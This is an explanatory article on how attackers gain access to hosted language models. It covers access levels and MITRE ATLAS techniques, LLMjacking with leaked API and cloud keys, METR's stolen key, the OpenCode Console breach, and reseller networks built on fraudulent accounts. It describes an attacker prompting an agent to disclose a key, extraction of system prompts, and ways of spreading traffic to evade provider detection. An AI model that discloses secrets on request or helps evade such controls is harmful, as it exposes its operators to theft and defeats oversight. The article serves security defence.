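# How attackers gain access to AI systems through accounts and model interfaces, and what they learn there

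## What counts as access to an AI system?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Few users run one themselves. A company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google keeps the model on its own computers or a cloud firm's, and customers send it text over the internet and receive text in return. Engineers call this a hosted model. Hosting protects the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine how it behaves, because they stay on machines the provider controls. It also gives a very large number of strangers some access to the model by design.

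An attacker who logs in with another person's password, or who pays for an account, can query a model without breaking into the computers that run it. How much the attacker can learn or change depends on the kind of access, which ranges from typing into a chat window to holding a copy of the model's weights.

### The path of a request

A user's input usually passes through several pieces of software before it reaches a hosted model. The user types into an application, which might be a chat website, a phone app or a help window on a shop's page. The application's server turns the text into a request and sends it to the provider's inference API, the interface through which programs send input to a model and receive its output. Many companies route these requests through a gateway, which is software that holds keys for several model providers and forwards requests to them. This lets a company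 switch models, or keep one log for all of them, without rewriting its applications. The API checks the credential, counts the usage, often runs safety filters and passes the text to the model. The answer returns by the same route. A programmer with an account at the provider can skip the application and the gateway and send requests directly to the API.

The model usually receives more than the user's words. The application normally puts a system prompt before the user's first message, containing the operator's instructions, such as what tone to take and which subjects to refuse, and details such as the company's name. It may also add earlier messages, extracts from documents, and descriptions of tools, which are functions the model can call, such as one that looks up an order. All of this arrives as one sequence, with markers showing who each part came from. The model treats those parts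 differently only because it was trained to, so users can sometimes get it to repeat a system prompt that the operator meant to keep private.

### Tokens, logits and log-probabilities

Models handle text as tokens, short chunks that are often a word or a piece of a word, from a fixed vocabulary that commonly runs to tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. At each step the model computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next place in the text. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

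$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software then picks a token, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and starts again. The log-probability of token $i$ is $\log p_i = z_i - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$.

Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 4, 2 and 1. Their probabilities would be about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and their log-probabilities about −0.17, −2.17 and −3.17. The gaps between the log-probabilities equal the gaps between the logits, so a user who receives log-probabilities for every token also learns the logits, up to an unknown constant added to all of them. A user who receives only the chosen word learns much less, but can roughly estimate the probabilities by repeating the question many times and counting the answers. Some APIs return log-probabilities for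 a few of the most likely tokens. Chat windows generally don't, which makes it harder to work out a model's internals through them.

### Proving identity and having permission

Authentication verifies the identity of a person or program, while authorisation determines what they may do. An employee can prove her identity and still not be allowed to delete the company's database.

People usually log in with a password and sometimes a code from their phone. The site then issues a session token (unrelated to the tokens of text above), a temporary credential that the browser sends with every later request to prove the user has already logged in. A thief who copies a live session token can often skip both the password and the code. Programs tend to use an API key, a secret string that identifies the customer to bill. Anyone who has the key can use it, but the damage they can do depends heavily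 on the permissions and limits its owner set. One key may allow only calls to a single model under a spending cap, while another lets its holder read stored files.

A provider may also be unable to tell users apart when they reach its model through another company's application. A shop may authenticate each customer carefully but send all their queries to the provider using the shop's own key. If one customer in fifty thousand is probing the model, that customer's queries appear in the provider's records under the shop's name, unless the application passes along an identifier for each user.

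### Levels of access

Six levels of access cover most cases. What each level allows depends on the provider and the customer's settings, so the entries describe the usual arrangement. Fine-tuning, in the fourth row, means training an existing model further on a customer's own examples.

| Level | What the holder can send | What the holder can see | What the holder can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat account | Messages and files, within usage limits | Answers and the account's own past conversations | Personal settings and saved instructions |
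| Product with a model inside | Whatever the product accepts, such as a question or a form | The product's output, sometimes with traces of the model in logs or metadata | Usually nothing about the model, though its tools may act on the user's own records |
| Inference API | Complete requests in bulk, including a system prompt and tool descriptions | Output text, token counts, response times and, with some providers, log-probabilities | The content and settings of the holder's own requests |
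| Fine-tuning API | Training examples as well as requests | Measures of training progress and the answers of the adapted model | The behaviour of a private version; the provider's original stays as it was |
| Cloud administrator account | Management commands, and requests through the organisation's services | Configuration, usage records, often keys, and conversations where the organisation logs them | System prompts, choice of model, permissions and logging |
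| Full weights | Any input, offline, with no provider's limits or filters | Every parameter and every intermediate calculation, including all the logits | Anything in that copy of the model |

These kinds of access don't quite form a ranking from least to most. An administrator at a company that rents a hosted model may be able to read colleagues' conversations and switch off the logs, but can't see the model's weights. A hobbyist who downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights, has all the parameters but no access to other people's conversations. If a company runs a model on its own cloud machines, an administrator there can probably copy the weight files as well as read conversations.

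A higher level of access also doesn't reliably indicate a more dangerous person. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. According to IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026), the team found no correlation between an actor's risk level and whether they used the chat interface, the API or Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The risk scores are Anthropic's own, and the sample includes only accounts with enough detail to assess. The study also covers people who used Claude for cyberattacks, rather than people trying to learn about Claude. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that a plain chat account is harmless.

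### Model access in MITRE ATLAS

Many security teams take their common terms from MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on computers and networks. Both sort attacks into tactics, which are the attacker's goals at each stage, and techniques, which are the methods used to achieve them. MITRE (2026) now updates ATLAS monthly, so definitions can change quickly. Four techniques in the July 2026 release directly concern accounts and interfaces.

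In the technique MITRE calls Valid Accounts, an attacker obtains and abuses the credentials of existing accounts to gain initial access, a first foothold in a system. MITRE counts API keys as credentials, along with usernames and passwords. These credentials may lead the attacker to more AI artifacts, such as models and datasets, and may carry extra privileges, such as the right to overwrite artifacts used in development or production. Valid Accounts therefore appears under two tactics, Initial Access and Privilege Escalation.

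MITRE's AI Model Inference API Access covers an attacker who reaches a model through "legitimate access to the inference API". "Legitimate" here refers only to the means of access, since the attacker may be trying to identify the model's family, test an attack before using it, or feed harmful input to the target. MITRE adds that many systems rely on the same models and share their weaknesses, so an attacker can look for a flaw through the API and then exploit it in an unrelated company's application.

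AI-Enabled Product or Service covers indirect access, in which the attacker reaches a model by using a product that relies on it. Logs or metadata may reveal details about the model.

Full AI Model Access, or white-box access, means complete knowledge of the model's architecture, its parameters and its class ontology, the set of categories it can output. An attacker with this access may copy the model and prepare attacks offline, where defenders have little chance of noticing. MITRE contrasts this with black-box attacks through an API, which generally work less well and need more queries, and which the victim may be monitoring. MITRE was describing predictive models such as image classifiers, but the trade-off probably holds for language models too. Weights are harder to get than API access, but an attacker who has them can use the model without leaving further records on the provider's servers,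 as API queries do.

None of the four definitions exactly fits a fine-tuning customer or a cloud administrator. An intruder with an administrator's stolen password would fall under Valid Accounts because of the clause on extra privileges.

MITRE files Valid Accounts under Initial Access but puts the other three techniques under AI Model Access, the next tactic in its catalogue. The definitions don't explain the split, but the reason is probably that an attacker can have one kind of access without the other. Initial access means a foothold in a system. Model access, as MITRE defines it, can come through the system that houses the model, a public API or a product, and the last two may require no foothold. A paying customer has model access without having broken into anything, and a thief in a company's email system may have no access to a model. If one tactic covered both, analysts would have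 to leave the customer out or count every customer as an intruder. Model access also comes in degrees, which limit what the attacker can try next.

Fourteen of the sixteen tactics in the July release cross-reference ATT&CK. The exceptions are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, which means preparing an attack on a particular model. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, a training company's glossary entry, describes these two stages as a blind spot for defenders who think only about hosts and networks. That seems right for model access, since a customer's probing can look like ordinary traffic on a network monitor. The division between the catalogues may be changing, however, as MITRE's *Updates* (2026) announced AI-focused techniques for ATT&CK itself in October.

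ATLAS's scale of access mixes what attackers can do with what they know, which is a weakness here. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates the two and classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. The OECD, an intergovernmental body, groups access with capabilities in its summary of the NIST taxonomy and treats knowledge of the learning process separately. The distinction is useful because a reader of published papers may know a model's architecture but have no way to query it, while a customer may query it freely without knowing how it works. Much of what attackers do through an interface is an attempt to learn something about how the model works.

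### Stolen, false and honest accounts

An attacker's level of access doesn't show whose account they are using or how they got it. Much of the law and most of the defences depend on those two facts.

An attacker with stolen credentials uses a real customer's account. The customer pays for that use, and the attacker may be able to read the customer's files and conversations. The attacker may get the credentials without interacting with the model, through a phishing message or a key that a programmer left in public code. The customer may notice the misuse and can cancel the key.

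Attackers can also open accounts under false pretences. They might sign up under an invented name, hide a location the provider doesn't serve, or run hundreds of accounts that pose as unrelated customers. MITRE's ATLAS lists this technique as Establish Accounts, under Resource Development, which covers preparations for an attack. These accounts have no rightful owner to complain about strange activity, so the provider has to find them, and an attacker who loses one can try to open another.

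People can also probe a model through legitimate accounts. They give their real names, pay, and ask questions whose answers reveal something about the model or its training. Academic researchers do this, and competitors might too. Because the credentials are valid, stricter identity checks achieve little. The provider can only limit what the interface returns, or how often and for what purpose people may use it.

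Real incidents don't always fit a single category. A thief who runs queries on a stolen key combines Valid Accounts with inference API access. Reseller networks pool many accounts or keys and sell access to models through them, and a buyer may not know whether the accounts are stolen or false. A researcher can register truthfully and then violate the provider's terms.

### One request from three positions

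Suppose a logged-in customer asks an online furniture shop's customer-service assistant when her sofa will arrive. Her browser sends the question with her session token. The application checks the token, then assembles a request from the shop's system prompt, her last few messages and the description of a tool for looking up orders. The gateway adds the shop's API key and forwards the request to the provider. The model's first output is a call to the lookup tool. The application confirms that the order belongs to this customer, fetches the record and sends it back to the model in a second request. The model then writes that the sofa will arrive on Thursday.

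The customer sees her question, a short pause and an answer. She doesn't see the system prompt, the tool call or the second request, and she may not see the name of the model. She can still guess at these from the wording of the answers, what the assistant refuses to discuss and how long it takes to respond.

The API customer here is the developer who maintains the shop's assistant. The developer can see both requests in full, the raw output, the token counts, the model's name and possibly log-probabilities. The developer can also send the same request a thousand times with small changes to the system prompt, which the shopper cannot do. Someone who stole only the API key would have less access than the developer. The thief could send new requests at the shop's expense, but the shop's system prompt and its customers' past conversations are stored in the application and the gateway. The thief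 could not read them with the key unless the provider also stored them and the key gave permission to read them.

The shop's cloud administrator has an account that covers the whole service. It shows usage and cost, the permissions of every employee and program, and often the place where the API key is stored. If the shop logs conversations, the administrator can also read the customer's question about the sofa, along with everyone else's conversations. The administrator could rewrite the refund rules in the system prompt for every later customer, point the assistant at a different model, or turn off the logging. An intruder with the administrator's password could do the same, but would still have to get into the provider's own systems to copy the weights.

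## How do attackers get hold of other people's accounts and keys?

In May 2024 the cloud security company Sysdig described an attack in which intruders exploited an outdated version of Laravel, a framework for building websites, and obtained the victim's credentials for Amazon's cloud service. They then tried to reach the Claude models that the account could run. *Researchers Uncover 'LLMjacking' Scheme Targeting Cloud-Hosted AI Models* (The Hacker News, 2024) reports that they tested credentials for several providers with a script that checked what each credential allowed and how large its quota was, without putting a real question to a model. The script also worked with a proxy program that lets outsiders use a pool of accounts without seeing the credentials, so Sysdig suspected that the intruders meant to sell access. Sysdig named the practice LLMjacking, and the word now covers most uses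 of stolen credentials to run language models at the victim's expense.

At first, the thieves used models that the victims had already switched on. Later in 2024, CyberInsider reports, they were using stolen cloud credentials to switch on models themselves. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, they had stolen access to it the next day, according to Dark Reading's *LLM Hijackers Quickly Incorporate DeepSeek API Keys*. Some wanted free use for themselves, while others sold access to people whom a provider had banned or who lived in sanctioned countries, according to Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024).

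### Why AI keys attract thieves

A thief who has an API key usually needs nothing else to use it. The provider can't ask for a code from the owner's phone, because the programs that use keys often run with nobody there to enter the code.

A developer may also copy the same key to a laptop, a test server, a coding assistant and the company's gateway, and any of those copies can leak. The owner can disable every copy by cancelling the key, but that breaks every program that relies on it, so busy teams have a reason to put off replacing old keys.

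AI keys differ from most other secrets mainly in how quickly a thief can use them. The first request yields costly computation, whereas someone who steals a customer database has to find a buyer, and someone who steals a card number has to get goods out of a shop. The closest older crime is cryptojacking, in which intruders mine cryptocurrency on a victim's servers. Those intruders can take only as much computation as the captured hardware provides, while a thief with an AI key draws on the provider's data centres and is limited by the account's quota.

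Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* reports that buyers on criminal forums pay for corporate AI accounts, but nobody there pays much for a private person's. Its source is Jamie Collier, an adviser at Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks attackers, who spoke to journalists in Warsaw. Corporate accounts probably sell for more because they usually have larger quotas, and a company's normal traffic may be heavy enough to hide a stranger's.

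### Keys in public code and web pages

The simplest leak happens when a programmer writes a key directly into code to get it working, then publishes the code on GitHub, where developers store and share software. Deleting the key afterwards may not help, because the repository keeps earlier versions. Google observed one group collecting keys from public GitHub repositories and testing them with requests too small to set off the victims' alerts, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills*.

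Web pages also leak keys, because a browser has to download a page's code before running it, and any visitor can read that code. If a developer lets the page call a model directly, the key is in the code that every visitor downloads. The furniture shop described earlier avoids this by keeping its key in the gateway.

The security firm Truffle Security found 2,863 live Google API keys exposed online, according to The Daily Perspective's *Google's $82,000 Wake-Up Call* (2026). Thieves could have found these keys, but the count gives little indication of how many they did find. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has responded to cases in which attackers fed accidentally exposed credentials into a reseller network within minutes, and the charges came to nearly a million dollars before anyone stopped them. To act that quickly, the attackers must be searching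 for keys automatically.

Even a much smaller bill can ruin a small company. Three developers in Mexico normally spent about $180 a month on AI services. Between 11 and 12 February 2026, someone got hold of their Google Cloud key and in roughly two days ran up a bill of $82,314.44 on Google's Gemini text and image models, according to Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026). The developers said they had asked Google for relief but had received no adjustment by early March. Their daily spending rose nearly 7,000-fold; the increase of about 455-fold given in press reports compares two days' spending with a month's. The story rests on one developer's Reddit post, according to Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*, and it doesn't establish how the key got out.

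### Cloud credentials and the group UNC6993

A cloud credential can be more useful to an attacker than an AI key, since its holder may be able to create new keys. Cloud credentials are prominent in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), which Google published on 2 November with its incident-response firm, Mandiant. Sugue's *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (2026) reports that the findings draw on Mandiant's work across several cloud and model providers, for victims in North America, South America and Asia Pacific. The victims included financial, retail, technology and transport companies.

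Attackers in these cases looked for either valid keys or model interfaces that owners had left open to the internet. Help Net Security reports that they most often got in with a stolen cloud credential. This could be a service account key, which identifies a program to the cloud provider much as a password identifies a person, a GitHub access token, or an active session token. A GitHub token can also give an attacker access to a company's cloud accounts, because companies connect their code repositories to those accounts so that new software can go live automatically. In a case from Google's September report on AI misuse, a developer accidentally exposed a GitHub token, and an intruder used it to enter the company's Google Cloud environment and run AI systems there at the company's expense.

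Google tracks one group as UNC6993, using the "UNC" prefix for a cluster of activity it hasn't yet matched to a known group. UNC6993 used a misconfigured service account key to break into a victim's cloud instance, a rented virtual computer, and from there reached an AI API. It then tried to create more API keys and enable more services in victims' cloud projects, quickly running up over $100,000 in charges, according to Google, as quoted in TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*.

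In several of Mandiant's cases, the victim's AI services were switched off until the attackers turned them on with stolen access keys. This means a company can receive a large bill for language models even if it has never used one.

### Malware, stolen sessions and fake portals

Some malware exists mainly to copy credentials. It searches an infected computer for saved passwords and session tokens and sends them to its operator, who can use or sell them. Newer versions also target the settings files of AI tools on developers' machines, according to ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度*, a Japanese account of Google's September report. These files often hold paid API keys in plain text, mostly for convenience. A coding assistant that runs on a laptop needs the key for each request, and few developers would tolerate typing it in every time.

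Blackpanda's *LLMjacking* (2026), a case study by an incident-response company, describes how an attacker used one stolen, live login session to break into a logistics group in Singapore. The credential had appeared on a criminal marketplace a month before the attack, without the group's knowledge. The attacker gained administrator rights through a development environment with looser permissions than the main one, and took computing power for AI. Blackpanda thinks the session came from password-stealing malware on a device the group didn't manage, but it did not prove this. It found no data theft or lasting access.

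Attackers can also trick people into giving away access to a logged-in session. UNC6993 ran a fake portal for joining a group of language-model users. Visitors followed its instructions and pasted in data containing an active access token, which let the attackers bypass passwords and multi-factor authentication, such as codes from a phone.

The same problems are harder for a company to control with contractors. A contractor may work on a personal laptop, where the client can't install security software or see what else is running. The contractor may also have accounts with several clients, so one infected machine can let an intruder into all of them. If a client forgets to close an account when the job ends, there may be nobody watching it.

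### METR's stolen key

METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, has published an unusually detailed account of how it lost an API key (METR, 2026). In March 2026, it says, one of its researchers was running AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, on a personal machine rented from Amazon's cloud. The machine held a key for METR's general account with a model developer. The researcher had intentionally made the machine reachable from the internet but put it behind a Google login.

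An AI had written the application's code from plain-language requests, a practice called "vibe coding". The login check had a fail-open flaw, so when it broke, it let everyone in instead of blocking everyone until it was repaired. It failed without warning, and for several days anyone on the internet could use the application.

METR suspects that the attacker was looking through records of newly registered websites for names that suggested language models or agents. The attacker got METR's key by prompting an agent to reveal it, without needing to search the machine's files, and also added a credential for getting back into the machine. Over the next three weeks, the attacker used the key to run publicly available models, consuming about $600,000 worth of credits that the developer had given METR for free.

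That is nearly $29,000 a day, and METR gives three reasons why nobody noticed. First, its staff regularly run very large evaluations, some on unreleased models, and had grown used to odd errors about rate limits, the caps on how many requests an account can send in a given time. Many of those errors were spurious. Second, METR's usage dashboard didn't show rate-limited requests to all its users. Third, METR wasn't paying for the tokens, so it received no bill and had no natural ceiling on spending. At the time, it also had no way to set a limit on a key like this one.

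Staff eventually realised that the extra usage didn't come from any evaluation and traced it to the researcher's machine. METR revoked the researcher's access, replaced the credentials on that machine and told the model developer. Neither its own investigation nor a check by its security consultant, Calif, found any compromise beyond the one key.

METR also holds more sensitive credentials, including keys that give access to unreleased models, models without their usual safeguards, and models' hidden reasoning. The researcher had none of these, so the thief got a great deal of computation, but only from models that any paying customer could use.

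In May, hackers began a different sort of attack on METR, apparently for money and possibly to gain access to frontier models. Someone tipped METR off that it was being targeted. The attackers used AI agents heavily to look for weaknesses. They tried leaked passwords on METR's login services, tried to obtain access tokens, scanned newly deployed services and sent deceptive messages to staff. METR turned off nearly all its public services while it investigated.

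During the same period, METR's own public website for viewing evaluation transcripts had a bug that let a carefully built, read-only database query reach unpublished results. Some data about sensitive models had also ended up in the database by accident. METR took the service down early in the attack, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug, and METR paid a reward. The attackers had probed the service in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or seen any private data.

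The May campaign matters more to a model developer than the March theft, because a developer can guard its own accounts well and still depend on evaluators, suppliers and contractors who have special access to its models. After the March theft, METR clarified its rules on where employees and contractors may put its credentials, with particular attention to machines it doesn't run.

### Gateways, developer tools and packages

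Software that manages keys for other people is an obvious target. OpenCode, an AI coding agent, has a web service called Console where a team can store its provider keys. Console makes requests on the team's behalf, so members never see the keys. This means fewer copies on laptops, but it puts many customers' keys in one place.

On 16 October 2026 attackers got into an old system that OpenCode was retiring. The company warned that keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers might have leaked, and said 1.4% of Console users were affected, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*. That percentage covers only Console users, not the roughly 13 million monthly users that the chief executive claimed in July for OpenCode as a whole. The breach didn't affect OpenCode's better-known coding agent, which runs separately from Console.

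Developers soon reported unauthorised charges, most for hundreds of dollars and several for more than $1,000. Anthropic and Google blocked the keys they thought were compromised, while OpenAI returned credits to customers, according to UA.News' *Incident at OpenCode Console affected 1.4% of users*. Global Security Mag (2026) noted that four days after the attack, OpenCode still hadn't disclosed how the attackers got in.

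OpenCode called the incident a large-scale distillation attack, meaning the thieves wanted model outputs to train their own model. Some experts doubted this. Anyone reselling the stolen access would also send requests in bulk, so the charges alone aren't enough to tell what the thieves wanted.

Gateways have a further weakness because they issue keys too. A company may give each employee a limited gateway key and keep the providers' real keys in the gateway. Help Net Security reports that in one of Google's November cases, an attacker exploited a flaw in LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, that turned ordinary access keys into administrator credentials. Limits on employees' keys offer little protection against a flaw like that.

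Attackers can also put malicious code into the packages that developers download. Most modern software relies on hundreds of small packages written by other people, and installing one usually runs its code with the developer's own permissions, so the code can read any keys the developer keeps on that machine. Unit 42 points to two such campaigns, Shai-Hulud and Miasma, in npm, the main public library of JavaScript packages. It warns that the stolen credentials could supply resellers for years, which assumes that many owners won't replace their keys.

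Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reports that a group known as TeamPCP has begun attacking AI environments and the packages they depend on. Investigators found that intruders had tried to move from the compromised AI software into the victims' wider networks, in some cases for ransomware or extortion. Access to a model may have been a minor part of what those attackers gained.

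### What the thefts cost

*LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, in Infosecurity Magazine, quotes a Google report as saying that some of Mandiant's clients saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and that the total reached $1 million at some organisations before they cut off the attackers. In the most extreme case with published details, a supplier of stolen keys to a reseller network made more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours, leaving the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million. That is an average of at least 17 calls a second, at up to $2 each. A short question to a chatbot costs a small fraction of that, so the reseller's customers were probably sending very long inputs to expensive models or requesting long outputs from them.

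TechRadar reports even faster losses, writing that costs can reach six digits in six minutes, but nothing it quotes from Google supports that figure. Google refers to large spikes "in a matter of hours".

It is also safer to read headline amounts as the price of the computation that thieves used than as the victim's loss. The final loss may fall on the customer, the provider or both. METR's $600,000 was the commercial value of free credits. OpenAI returned credits after the OpenCode breach, and OpenCode said it was still reimbursing other users. The Mexican developers faced a bill, which Google might still have reduced.

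Thieves can also use up an account's quota. The provider then starts refusing the owner's requests, and any product that depends on the model may stop working. Sysdig's researchers warned of this risk in 2024. Such an outage could hurt a business even if the provider later waives every charge.

### Is LLMjacking growing?

This kind of theft is very probably growing, but the published figures don't show how fast. Many of the early ones, including Sysdig's 2024 figure of over $46,000 a day, are estimates of what an attack could cost. Sysdig's later figure of over $100,000 a day assumed heavy use of Claude 3 Opus, an expensive model at the time. The increase reflects the model's price at least as much as anything the thieves did.

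Articles disagree about the period covered by another much-repeated number, 85,000 requests. CyberInsider says that Sysdig recorded more than 85,000 requests to Amazon's model service on 11 July 2024 alone. Security Solutions Media's *The Rise of LLMjacking* gives the same number for all of July. Either way, one thief can send that many requests, so the number doesn't show whether there were more victims.

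John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's Threat Intelligence Group, told the *Financial Times* that the group had seen significant growth in 2026, as relayed in LB.ua's *FT* (2026). His remark combined the sale of stolen credentials for public AI tools with the theft of computing power by groups that want to run their own models. Collier said in Warsaw that Google had seen only a few incidents at the start of the year and now saw a whole ecosystem, in which some criminals break in and others sell the access. Both men see the problem closely, but neither gave a count. Their employer also sells security services, as do Sysdig and Palo Alto Networks.

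ITmedia reports that the average price of an AI account on the forums that Google monitors more than doubled in 2026, while the numbers of buyers and sellers both rose dramatically. More thefts alone should have lowered prices, so the rise suggests that demand grew faster than supply, although part of it may come from newer models that cost more to use legitimately. The figures cover only those forums, and a seller's advertisement doesn't prove that the account exists.

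Known incidents are a poor sample of all thefts. Mandiant sees victims who noticed something and could pay for help, and reporters hear about the enormous bills. Thieves who want to keep their access have good reason to avoid running up large bills. In 2025, Dark Reading described proxies that spread their traffic over dozens or hundreds of credentials so that no single owner would notice. One proxy held 55 DeepSeek keys, and each owner might have seen only a slightly higher bill. The known cases probably overstate the typical loss and understate the number of victims. Vendors can also find more cases in a given year just because more of their clients have started looking. A count of the keys that providers cancel for misuse, published on the same basis each year, would be a better guide to the trend.

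## How do attackers gain access through accounts they open or rent?

An attacker without a stolen key can usually sign up for an account. Providers want new customers to start within minutes, so they tend to ask for little more than an email address, a phone number and a payment card. Someone who can buy these in bulk can open many accounts and rent access to people who can't. Some sellers also use stolen keys when they can get them.

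### Accounts with false details

Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, which gives people there a reason to hide where they are. The Chinese technology company Alibaba reached Claude partly through nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Anthropic's September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*. The people behind the accounts registered with disposable email addresses and paid with virtual cards, whose numbers a customer can generate on demand. They connected through residential proxies, which pass traffic through home internet connections so that it seems to come from an ordinary household. Anthropic says that proxy services selling access to Claude also use fake or stolen credit cards.

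Resellers in China have registered Claude accounts with bulk email addresses left over from earlier cryptocurrency ventures, according to DT Next's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage*. An address with some history probably looks less suspicious than a new one.

Attackers can automate much of the registration. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that UNC6201, a group it links to China, had tried to use a public script that opens premium accounts and immediately cancels them. The script's makers claim that it also gets past the picture puzzles and text-message codes meant to block automated sign-ups. Google reported only an attempt, so it isn't clear how many working accounts the group obtained. But an attacker who can automate registration loses little when a provider closes an account, because it is easy to open another.

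As providers have tightened their checks, some resellers have switched from fake personal identities to fake businesses. DT Next reports that they set up shell companies in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and the United States, which sign enterprise agreements with Anthropic or with Amazon's cloud service. Setting up a shell company takes more work than creating an email address, but heavy use looks normal on the account it gets.

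### Free credits, student accounts and start-up programmes

Resellers collect the free computation that providers offer to attract customers. Matt Lenhard, a software engineer, first encountered this while working on an AI gateway, where users opened accounts in bulk to get the free credits (*An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, Lenhard, 2026). Abusers then turned to the company's customer-support chatbot, which also let them use a model without paying.

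*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, February 2026) lists educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up organisations as the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. It doesn't explain why, but the people these programmes serve often lack the records a provider would normally check, since a student has no company and a new start-up has no trading history. Security researchers can also explain strange prompts as part of their work.

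Researchers at the identity-security company Okta found a service that resells Claude access at low prices, The Hacker News reported in August 2026. The service's advertising attributes those prices to bonuses such as the $100 credit that Amazon gives some new cloud accounts. The service adds those accounts to its pool and charges customers 5–15% of the official price per token. At that rate, a $100 credit brings in $5 to $15, so the service profits only if opening another account costs less than that. A configuration error revealed that the service had 881 users.

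### Shared subscriptions

A premium subscription to ChatGPT or Claude can cost up to $200 a month. It comes with a usage allowance, and a subscriber who doesn't use all of it can sell access to the rest. For example, a reseller could buy one subscription for $200 and charge 20 people $20 each to share it. The reseller would take in $400, and each buyer would pay a tenth of the normal price. This works as long as the 20 buyers don't all use the account heavily at the same time.

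Pooling of this kind is one of the most common explanations developers give for cheap Claude access, according to IBTimes UK's *Turns Out There's a Huge Black Market for Claude AI Tokens*. They also say resellers repackage promotional credits, educational discounts and corporate rates. These explanations come largely from an online forum, where participants also alleged that some operators pay with stolen cards but offered no evidence of how many do.

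### How a reseller network works

A reseller network needs a pool of accounts and keys, a gateway in front of the pool, and a supply of new accounts to replace banned ones. A buyer pays for a key issued by the reseller, not by the model's provider. The buyer's software sends each request to the gateway, which checks the key, deducts the cost from the buyer's balance, picks an account from the pool and forwards the request using that account's credential. The answer returns through the gateway. If an account has hit its limit or the provider has closed it, the gateway can try another, and the buyer may notice only a short delay.

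The provider sees only the reseller's account, much as it saw only the furniture shop's, except that the shop had given its real name.

Setting up such a gateway takes little skill. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines 17 of these services, which it calls shadow APIs, and reports that 11 ran on freely available software for combining and redistributing access to models. The software also has ordinary uses. The paper applies the term only to services that get around regional restrictions, sell access on their own credentials and don't document where the requests go, which excludes companies that openly route requests to several providers.

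Several businesses also divide the work. Lenhard describes a four-layer market, from merchants who source accounts at the top to developers who buy cheap tokens at the bottom. A gateway operator can therefore buy replacement accounts without knowing how to register them.

Anthropic calls the largest networks "hydra clusters". They spread their traffic over Anthropic's own API and other companies' cloud platforms, so no single ban can stop them. In February, Anthropic described one that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. That network also mixed requests meant for training other models with those of unrelated customers, which made the training requests harder to pick out.

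A single account can mix traffic from many unrelated people. In its September report, Anthropic describes an account that looked like one user but was a relay serving more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of them used it for about an hour to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. The account's history combined all these customers' activity, so it could not be used to judge the account as if it belonged to one person.

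Attackers can quickly replace banned accounts. Anthropic says that after it banned Alibaba's pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba soon moved its traffic to a second pool. Some accounts in the second pool had also carried requests from two other Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so the three companies apparently shared a supplier. LB.ua, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that some sellers on criminal markets promise buyers free new credentials if a provider blocks the first ones.

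### Five or six requests a day

The same September report contains the clearest published example of traffic spread thinly over a network of accounts. Anthropic says that Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

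That comes to about 56 requests per account over the ten days, or between five and six a day if the gateway spread them evenly. Many honest customers send more than that in a morning. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or up to about 860 per account on average. A provider that looked only for unusually busy accounts might catch Alibaba's campaign but would almost certainly miss the gateway's accounts, unless it could link them in some other way.

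These figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. Anthropic says it attributes the campaigns with high confidence, but it hasn't published the account records that would let outsiders check. Resellers advertise in public, so there is independent evidence that large reseller networks exist, but the claims about which company was behind which accounts rest mostly on Anthropic's word.

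### From hobbyists to a market

People were already sharing small proxies of this kind in 2023. A hobbyist would gather keys, often ones that careless programmers had published, put them behind a proxy and post its address in a chat group, sometimes for free. Many users wanted long role-play conversations, which use a lot of tokens. The proxy with 55 DeepSeek keys that Dark Reading reported on in 2025 was closer in size to these than to the hydra clusters Anthropic described.

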